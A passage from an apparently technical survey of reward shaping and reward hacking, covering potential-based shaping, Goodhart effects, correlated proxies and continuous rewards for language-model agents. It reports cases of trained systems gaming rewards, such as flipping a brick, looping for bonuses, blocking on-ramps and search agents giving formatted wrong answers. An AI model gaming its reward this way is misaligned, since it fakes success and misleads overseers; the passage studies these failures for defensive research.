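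Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, notes that practitioners sometimes skip the discount and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Standing still then earns exactly 0. The exact guarantee is gone, but the damage is easy to calculate, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is proper potential-based shaping. The remaining term is an ordinary per-step reward of Φ, scaled to 1% when γ = 0.99.

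### What happens when the episode ends

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An agent in a state with potential 0 can end the episode through either of two exits. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the worthless exit and about 110 for the better one. If both exits have a potential of zero, the shaped rewards equal the task rewards of 0 and 100.

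Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last move instead. This only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the exits can also have unequal potentials.

Time limits are harder to handle. Grześ sets the potential to zero there too, because a cut-off is also a final state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at the cut-off, which leaves a term of γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return. Their episodes last up to 324 steps, so this term is only about 4% of the final potential. In a 50-step task like the gripper's, it would be about 60%, a sizeable extra reward for ending close to the target.

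When potentials are negative, the zero rule rewards ending the episode, whether in success or failure. Ending it from state s earns −Φ(s), which is positive. A gripper 1 m from its target earns +1 for triggering its safety stop, compared with 0.03 for moving 2 cm toward the target.

Triggering the safety stop is still not the best policy, because reaching the target earns the same shaping total of 1 plus the success reward. But an agent that has never succeeded has no experience of the success reward, and the stop gives the largest immediate reward it has found. This leaves a gap in safety, because the optimality guarantee covers only the policy's return and not what the agent breaks while learning.

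### Shifting the potential by a constant

A designer who dislikes these incentives can add a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones. The reward then falls by (1 − γ)c on each ordinary step and by c on the last step. The discounted return of every episode that reaches a final state falls by exactly c, so the best policy stays the same apart from any time-limit effect, but the individual rewards look quite different. The table shows what the gripper earns from shaping in one step at γ = 0.99, with c = 0 and c = 1.

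| In one step, the gripper | From 1 m, Φ = −d | From 1 m, Φ = 1 − d | From 10 cm, Φ = −d | From 10 cm, Φ = 1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves 2 cm closer | +0.030 | +0.020 | +0.021 | +0.011 |
| moves 0.5 cm closer | +0.015 | +0.005 | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| stands still | +0.010 | 0 | +0.001 | −0.009 |
| moves 0.5 cm away | +0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.014 |
| ends the episode | +1.00 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

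The shift removes the reward for waiting and for triggering the safety stop, but it also penalizes small advances near the target, where the gripper most needs to make them. It also reduces the immediate gain from success. Entering the zone from 6 cm away incurs a penalty of 0.94, so a success reward of 1 leaves a net gain of only 0.06.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) proved in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no shift fully removes these wrong signs when the potential is continuous. With a positive potential, an improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward, and with a negative potential, a retreat smaller than |Φ(s)|(1 − γ)/γ earns a positive one. For Φ = −d, this means that retreats of up to about 1 cm earn a positive reward at a distance of 1 m, as do retreats of up to about 1 mm at 10 cm. From any given position,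 though, moving closer always earns more than standing still, and standing still earns more than retreating, so the sign matters only if the agent compares each reward with something fixed.

Q-learning does exactly that at the start of training. Müller and Kudenko showed that when all estimates begin at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if

task reward + shaping reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

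With Q₀ = 0 and no task reward yet, any positive shaping reward makes an action look better than the untried ones. An agent that happens to stand still at 1 m will then tend to do it again. If Q₀ is too high, even good actions look worse than untried ones, and the agent has to try everything else first.

They demonstrated this on a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, under which the best actions earn exactly 0 and all others earn less. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, although their performance took a while to settle. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 did not learn the task within 100,000 steps, even with the same potential.

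Starting estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. Their formula gives the constant that cancels both Q₀ and the usual task reward per step. In a grid task that rewarded only reaching the goal, they tested three starting values with three constants, and an agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting value.

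The matching shift worked less reliably when every step had a task reward of −1. At γ = 0.95, it lowers all the potentials by about 20, so the agent gets a large bonus when an episode ends, even if it ends by timing out. Some agents kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out, and runs either succeeded very quickly or didn't succeed.

The shift also mattered with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of -1. Agents solved this task reliably with only two of the shifts tested, and the shift that cancelled the step penalty worked best. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step. Shifts in one direction beat training without shaping, while shifts in the other direction left performance close to zero.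 Each setting had ten runs.

Müller and Kudenko also recommend potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal. If the shift is right, the smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward is the same everywhere. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.3% of the distance from start to goal. However, as with the bell-shaped reward, the signal is weak far from the goal. The same small step earns about 32 times less at the start than near the goal.

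### Lava, walls and a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested several of these gaps together in 160 training runs on two grid tasks. In both, the agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. A line with a single opening crosses the grid, and its position changes every episode. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. Reaching the goal earns a reward close to 1, with slightly less for slower routes.

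They trained every agent with PPO and changed only the reward. One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal and another was the negative shortest-path distance, each scaled to −1 at the start. A third version rewarded straight-line progress without penalizing retreat, so it wasn't potential-based. They preregistered their main comparisons. The table shows the area under the success curve, averaged over ten runs. The area is 1 for an agent that succeeds from the beginning and 0 for one that never succeeds.

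| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress bonus without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped. Without shaping, agents failed mainly because they couldn't find the opening. With the larger view, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the agent had crossed the lava line. The shortest path goes through the opening, while the straight line often leads into lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference.

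In the wall task, agents learned well without shaping, so shaping could add little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002). Both potentials carry the same guarantee as using no potential, yet their effects range from a large benefit to a measurable slowdown.

**Deaths in the lava.** Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause more deaths early in training, and it did. These are the shares of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps:

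| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths with either view, and the shortest-path potential did so with the smaller view. Deaths are harmless in a grid simulation, but they would matter a great deal for a robot that learns on real hardware.

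Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the straight-line potential of the squares next to the lava, but this neither improved learning nor reduced early deaths, which came to 56.3%. The change was unlikely to work because the zero rule requires the lava itself to have a potential of zero. A lower potential beside the lava therefore raises the reward for leaving that square in any direction, including into the lava. It also discourages the agent from using the opening, which lies in the same line.

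**Loops under the progress bonus.** None of the 20 agents with the unpenalized bonus learned either task. They looped in almost every episode and collected a bonus of 11.0 to 11.5 before time ran out. If spread evenly over 324 steps, that bonus is worth about 3.3 after discounting, whereas going straight to the goal returns less than 2, even with the task reward included. These agents therefore meet the previous section's test for reward hacking. The straight-line potential used the same distances but penalized retreating, and it caused no comparable looping, so the loops came from the missing penalty.

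Some agents got stuck in loops even with the guarantee of potential-based shaping in place. In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while the other seven ended with success rates of 94% or more. All ten agents without shaping learned. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than episodes that reached the goal (about 2.1), which suggests that the small reward for standing still caused the failures.

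Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested that explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, compared with three of ten before, a difference that means little with so few runs. Looping was also about as common as before, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole cause. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from the agent's small view, since the potential depends on a full map that the agent never sees. The software's automatic rescaling of rewards could also be responsible, but neither idea has been tested.

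The lava result is the best-supported result in this study, because it appeared with both views and in comparisons chosen in advance. The death rates and the loops come from exploratory analysis, although the increase in deaths is large and follows from the formula. All of these results come from one algorithm with one set of hyperparameters.

### A running humanoid

Shaping may work differently on robots with many joints than in small grids. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds while controlling its ten leg joints. The baseline reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and effort. They added three bell-shaped terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 cm and a symmetrical leg posture. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, while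 the other used them as potentials. They tuned the weights of both versions and trained each ten times, along with the baseline alone.

All three versions ended with similar scores on the baseline reward. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. The potential-based results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 for the baseline alone.

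The two versions differed more when the researchers multiplied the weight of one term at a time by factors from 0.1 to 10. The results of the potential-based version barely changed. In the direct version, large weights led the robot to satisfy the added term at the expense of running. The term for an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version held the body at 59.6 cm, almost exactly the height the designers had guessed, while the potential-based version settled at 63.9 cm and scored better on the baseline reward.

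Both versions also corrected a fault in the baseline agents, which ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. A potential can't change which policy is best, so the baseline agents probably picked up the inward gait early and never unlearned it. The extra terms guided the search away from that gait, as shaping is meant to do.

Strictly speaking, the potential-based version lacked the guarantee because Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term after finding that discounting the potentials made learning unstable. By the formula above, this is equivalent to adding 1% of a direct reward to exact shaping. Going by the weights they list, the added reward was 100 to 500 times smaller than the corresponding terms in the direct version. It would have stayed small even at ten times the weight, which fits the low sensitivity they found.

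The experiment suggests an easy change, since one extra line of code can turn any term that depends only on the state into a potential. But it covered only one robot and three mild posture terms, and the baseline reward was already dense enough for the robot to learn to run without them. The lava task, where agents without shaping often failed to find the way through, is the harder test of whether a potential can guide exploration. The outcome there depended on the choice of distance.

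## How rewarded features come apart from success

Potential-based shaping preserves the task's own reward, so it doesn't help when that reward measures the wrong thing. Designers often reward a feature that has accompanied success in the behaviour they have seen. Training then changes the behaviour, and the feature may no longer accompany success.

### The brick that the robot flipped

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm never learned the task from a reward for stacking alone, so they added rewards for the stages on the way:

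| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approach the first brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| Arm grasps the brick | 0.25 |
| Arm carries the brick towards the second one | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The arm received the grasping reward once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the paper describes as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one version, however, the researchers measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over.

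A DeepMind blog post made the case famous by describing an arm rewarded for the height of the brick's underside. A co-author of the post later clarified that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm. Once the underside was above 3 cm, the arm gained nothing by raising it further, for instance by placing the brick upside down on the other one.

Flipping may not have been the best policy under the full reward. An attempt lasts 150 steps. In an example with invented timings, an arm that flips the brick at step 20 and then does nothing earns 0.25 × 130 = 32.5, while an arm that grasps the brick at step 50 and stacks it at step 80 earns at least 0.25 × 30 + 70 = 77.5. By the earlier test, an arm that kept flipping under the full reward would therefore be stuck, even though it was exploiting a faulty term. If the arm were trained on the grasping reward alone, flipping would simply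 be reward hacking.

Popov and colleagues also report that the stage rewards sometimes led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Although stacking requires a grasp, many grasps don't allow it. The arm still learned the task with the complete set of stage rewards. It also learned from the stacking reward alone when attempts started at random points along successful attempts, which removes the need to reward grasping.

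### How training breaks the link

The counts below are invented. They show how a feature can be a good sign of success before training and a poor one afterwards.

| | Lifts the brick | Flips the brick | Doesn't raise the underside | Lifts as a share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 early attempts | 16 | 4 | 980 | 80% |
| 1,000 attempts after training | 50 | 900 | 50 | 5% |

The correlation between raising the brick's underside and lifting the brick falls from 0.89 in early attempts to 0.05 after training. Of the 20 early attempts that raise the underside, 16 lift the brick, so rewarding a raised underside looks reasonable to a designer who checks them. After training, 950 attempts raise the underside, but only 50 of those lift the brick.

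Training favoured flips, even though lifts were four times as common at first, because both earn the same reward and the policy update depends on how well each action scores on average. Suppose attempts to lift the brick succeed 30% of the time, because the fingers have to close in the right place, and attempts to flip it succeed 95% of the time. Trying to flip then earns about three times as much reward on average. An early policy that reaches for the brick from above might rarely try to flip it, but training will reinforce flipping once it does.

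The number of lifts still rose from 16 to 50, so a designer who only counted lifts would see progress, and one who only watched the reward would see near-perfect performance. To find the problem, the designer has to check how many of the *current* policy's rewarded attempts succeed. The same check applies to rewards for keeping a car in the centre of its lane or for matching the words of a reference answer.

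### When the setting changes

A correlation can also break when the agent meets a situation the designer didn't consider. In the main example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer expects a robot to drive over dirt and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, and drives straight through it.

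In a second version, the robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly in the original setting, so the designer could base the reward on either one and get the same behaviour there. In the new setting, one sensor misidentifies lava as grass and the other misidentifies it as the target. If the reward relies on the sensor that identifies lava as the target, the robot may head for the lava.

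The two kinds of failure need different checks. Inspecting the trained policy's rewarded attempts in the original setting would expose the flipped bricks, but it wouldn't reveal the danger of lava, because that setting has none. The two kinds can also combine, as in the lava robot, which plans a new route for each map and so seeks out squares where its reward is too high.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that

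P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the original setting, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one. No original map contained lava, so a true reward with a huge lava penalty explains the designer's choice as well as one with no penalty. The robot samples many possible true rewards and plans for the worst case. If the samples value a lava square at −10, 0 and +10, it counts the square as −10 and takes a longer route over dirt.

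In tests on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that maximized the reward as written, even when the designer had built no feature for detecting lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as the target.

This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the original setting. This is false for the flipped brick, so the method is better suited to new settings than to faults that appear during training in the original one.

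### Why almost any proxy can fail

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2.

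A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. No choice of rooms then earns more than another under the proxy while being worth less to the owner. But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

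Random choices also make their general theorem strict. When policies can make random choices, two reward functions are unhackable only if at least one is constant or both rank policies identically.

Suppose an agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start of an episode and follow the chosen one throughout. If the two rewards share no best policy, switching from the best policy under the true reward to the best policy under the proxy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If they share no worst policy, switching from the worst policy under the proxy to the worst under the true reward does the same. Otherwise, both rewards can be rescaled so that a shared best policy returns 1 and a shared worst policy returns 0. Suppose another policy then returns 0.7 under the proxy and 0.4 under the true reward. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.55 and the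 worst policy otherwise returns 0.55 under both. Switching from this mixture to the other policy raises the proxy return from 0.55 to 0.7 and lowers the true return from 0.55 to 0.4. Such a switch is always possible unless every policy has the same rescaled return under both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically. A separate proof covers agents that choose each action from the current state alone.

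The theorem still holds if a designer considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible under the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that it holds for any set containing a continuous range of policies around some point, as both of these sets do.

For nearly any finite list of policies, by contrast, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that rules out lists such as two policies and a third that chooses between them by coin toss. Every non-constant reward ranks the third policy between the other two, so two such rewards either agree on the whole order or reverse it.

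The shortest useful list of policies contains a trusted reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* shows that, for this list, its repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable if the optimized policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues sought, but it covers the two policies a designer is most likely to compare.

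None of this gives the probability that a particular reward will fail. The definition counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training is unlikely to reach them. For example, a dishwashing agent that solved climate change would score poorly on the proxy reward for washing dishes and very well on the true reward for human values, but no one expects training to produce such an agent. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about *simple* behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward. An agent may pass through these early in training, leading designers to trust the proxy before the true reward starts to fall.

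### How the true reward can rise and then fall

This pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically.

A policy's *visit counts* are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These numbers are the coordinates of a point representing the policy. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional convex shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

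Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to move along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose there are two dimensions, both rewards have length 1, and the face's outward direction is 30° from the proxy's, on the same side as the true reward. The table shows how much each return changes per unit of movement.

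| | Before reaching the face | Sliding along the face |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| True reward, 20° from the proxy | +0.94 | +0.17 |
| True reward, 60° from the proxy | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The true reward falls in the last row because its direction is 60° from the proxy's, while the face's outward direction is 30° from the proxy's. As training continues, the policy reaches faces whose outward directions are closer to the proxy's, so the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward is more likely to fall.

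This suggests stopping training when the proxy rises by less than sin θ per unit of movement, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. Until then, the true reward can't fall. In the example, the proxy rises by 0.50 per unit once the policy reaches the face, so training can continue if θ is 20° (sin θ = 0.34) but should stop if θ is 60° (sin θ = 0.87).

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls in small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated tasks. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases, based on 30,400 data points. Their stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a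 reliable upper limit on the angle, which a designer who can't measure the true objective may not have.

The experiments show that falls are common enough to occur without an unusual loophole, and that many imperfect proxies cause no fall. But the 19.3% figure is not an estimate of how often handwritten rewards fail, because no designer chose these proxies to suit a task, none of the environments involved a robot or a neural network, and the figure counts falls of any size.

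A proxy's typical error on ordinary behaviour can be a poor guide to how reliable it will be under training, because the size of its rare errors also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true objective plus an error and considers what happens when training selects ever higher proxy scores. In its account, selection keeps helping if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that harm can also occur when the error depends on the true objective, and gave an example with frequent extreme errors.

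### Correlation under a reference policy

Almost no proxy is unhackable, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more realistic standard. It calls a proxy *correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a chosen reference policy visits. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

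One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. This sped up traffic on the highway, while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

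The invented Lego counts show why a high correlation gives limited protection against reward hacking. If the early policy is the reference and each attempt is a single choice, the correlation between proxy reward and lifting is 0.89. Yet a policy that always flips the brick earns the full proxy reward and never lifts it. The correlation is high because the early policy flipped the brick only four times in 1,000 attempts, which barely lowered it. By this definition, the always-flipping policy counts as reward hacking because it lifts the brick less often than the reference. The trained policy in the table does not, even though most of its reward comes from flips, because it lifts the brick 50 times instead of 16.

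Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true reward can change:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference's. It grows fastest when the new policy often does something the reference rarely does.

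For the policy that always flips, the proxy gain is 7.0 standard deviations, but χ² is 249 and the term subtracted from the gain is 7.1. The limit is therefore slightly negative, so the theorem can't rule out a loss. The theorem also requires the new policy to do only things the reference policy sometimes did. If none of the early attempts had flipped the brick, the correlation would have been 1, but the theorem wouldn't have covered flipping.

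The formula suggests subtracting a penalty from the proxy that grows with χ². The researchers tested this in five environments, using the median true reward of five runs:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
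| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The last three columns show what the researchers trained each policy on. In all five environments, policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, while those trained on the penalized proxy did better. In the pandemic task, though, the penalty recovered little of the possible improvement. The table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure true reward couldn't select that strength directly. The researchers chose these environments to study reward hacking, so failure in all five doesn't show how common it is.

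The penalty compares the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. This matters because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. In the insulin task, giving slightly less insulin at each step takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over time. A penalty based only on actions failed to improve on the reference policy in this task.

Even the better penalty doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which another policy beats the reference policy under both rewards, but the formula's lower limit never rises above zero. Following the limit in these cases avoids harm but may leave the agent with the reference policy.

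In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. But the designer still has to choose a value for the correlation. The correlation also places no limit on the true reward for anything the reference policy never does, so the worst possible reward for those actions can be arbitrarily bad.

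## Continuous rewards for language-model agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that click through software, search the web and call other programs, and many developers train them with reinforcement learning. Continuous rewards have had mixed results for these agents. Grading a click by its distance from the right button has worked well, but small extra scores for tidy formatting or successful tool calls have led agents to neglect the task.

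### Clicking on the right element

Suppose an agent sees a screenshot and the instruction "open the print menu", and must output where to click. Researchers call this skill *grounding*. The usual reward is 1 if the click lands inside the correct element's box and 0 otherwise, so a click one pixel outside the box gets the same reward as one on the far side of the screen.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced this rule with two bell curves. Their model outputs a box, and the centre of the box is the click. The first term, the point reward, is

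exp(−½ [(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the predicted centre to the true one. The widths follow the element's size. σx is half the element's width and σy is half its height, so a large panel tolerates a bigger error than a small icon. The second term, the coverage reward, measures how much a bell-shaped cloud around the predicted box overlaps with one around the true box. If the predicted box has the right size, this term simplifies to

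exp(−⅛ [(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

which is the same bell at twice the width. The total reward is the sum of the two terms.

Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, kept the hit-or-miss rule and graded only the hits. A click outside the box earns 0, and a click inside it earns

1 + exp(−C · d²)

Here d is 0 at the centre of the box and 1 anywhere on its edge, and C sets how quickly the reward falls off. The table compares the rewards for a button 100 pixels wide, as the click drifts sideways from the centre. (C = 1 is only an illustration.)

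| Distance from centre | Hit or miss | GUI-G², point | GUI-G², coverage | UI-AGILE, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 49 pixels (just inside) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 51 pixels (just outside) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 100 pixels | 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 200 pixels | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 300 pixels | 0 | 0.00000002 | 0.01 | 0 |

The GUI-G² reward is higher for near misses than for distant ones, and beyond about 200 pixels nearly all of that signal comes from the wider coverage term. But for an icon 20 pixels wide, the coverage term drops to 0.000004 at a distance of 100 pixels, so learning to click small icons still depends on some attempts landing fairly close.

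Tang and colleagues compared several rewards on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens that counts only hits:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 87.4% |
| Both bells, but only inside the box | 88.4% |
| Both bells, same width for every element | 87.8% |
| Coverage reward only | 90.2% |
| Point reward only | 92.1% |
| Both bells, width scaled to the element | 93.3% |

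Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers stopped rewarding near misses, and also when they gave every element's reward curve the same width. On ten hard examples tracked through training, the average distance to the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels with the scaled bell-shaped rewards, while it fluctuated between 200 and 400 pixels with the hit-or-miss rewards.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. Tang and colleagues list the model's accuracy before this training as 88.8%, so the hit-or-miss run ended slightly below where it started and is a weak baseline. They also report 91.4% for a variant described as having the same widths as the 93.3% model. Either the description is wrong or two runs of the same method can differ by about two points. The 5.9-point gap between the best reward and hit-or-miss is well above two points, but some of the smaller gaps in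 the table are not.

GUI-G²'s advantage over other distance rewards is also uneven. SE-GUI, a model of the same size trained on a simpler distance reward, scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark with high-resolution screens of professional software, SE-GUI scored 47.3% and GUI-G² scored 47.5%.

Lian and colleagues found that varying the reward among hits helped only slightly on ScreenSpot-v2, which agrees with the one-point gain from bell-shaped rewards given only inside the target. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the graded reward improved the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by about 10%.

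Their reward can't help when every attempt misses. This happened for 19% to 38% of the screenshots during the first pass through the training data. The researchers cropped each of these screenshots to a smaller area around the target and let the model try again, up to four attempts in all. They didn't centre the crop on the target, because the model could then have learned to click the middle of every picture. Cropping improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 12.4%, slightly more than the continuous reward did.

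### Marking points on a chart

Graded rewards can also get an agent to start using a tool. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the model could zoom, rotate pictures, and draw points and lines on them. Replacing a pass/fail reward with a graded one nearly tripled its use of the point-marking tool. The pass/fail reward required a mark within 10 pixels of the correct position, while the graded reward fell to 0 only when the mark was a quarter of the picture's diagonal away.

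On a chart of 768 × 576 pixels, that distance is 240 pixels. A mark placed at random lands within 10 pixels of a given point about once in 1,400 tries, but it lands within 240 pixels of a central point about 40% of the time. This probably explains the increase. Extra marks lower the reward, so the model can't earn a high reward by covering the chart with marks.

The effect on answers was much smaller than the effect on tool use. Accuracy on a benchmark of chart questions rose from 37.9% to 39.1%.

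The researchers used these tool rewards only in a first stage of training, and then rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. On questions about rotated and flipped documents, the two-stage method scored 77.3. Training on tool and answer rewards together scored 58.1, worse than the 62.6 from training without the tool rewards. The first stage also had a loophole when it included some upright documents. The model often reported that the original picture was already upright, so the researchers had to remove those examples.

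### A rising format score

Search agents have to find an answer and present it in a form that software can read, so designers often add a small score for correct formatting. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an agent that answers hard medical questions in Chinese by searching the web and reading pages. The format score rose throughout training, while the correctness score fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it reached its length limit, because a complete response earned the format score.

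A format score records only whether a response follows the format, so it is binary rather than continuous. It causes trouble because it adds an easier way to earn reward than finding the answer.

According to Lin and colleagues, this happened even though the format score made up only a small part of the total. GRPO's normalization could explain this, because it rescales even tiny differences in score to a standard size. If all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong and four of them are well formatted, those four get advantages of about +1 and the others about −1, whether formatting is worth 0.2 or 0.002. The agent can therefore learn only formatting from questions it never answers correctly.

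Verma describes the same pattern in a mathematics task, where the format score climbed to 1 and accuracy stayed at 0.

### The agent that stopped making slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write business presentations. The model had up to 35 turns per presentation and 14 tools, including ones to search the web, write a slide and review the deck. The deck's automatic score, between 0 and 1, combined checks of its structure and content with a language model's judgement of its design. The reward for each turn was the change in that score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the presentation earned 0.1.

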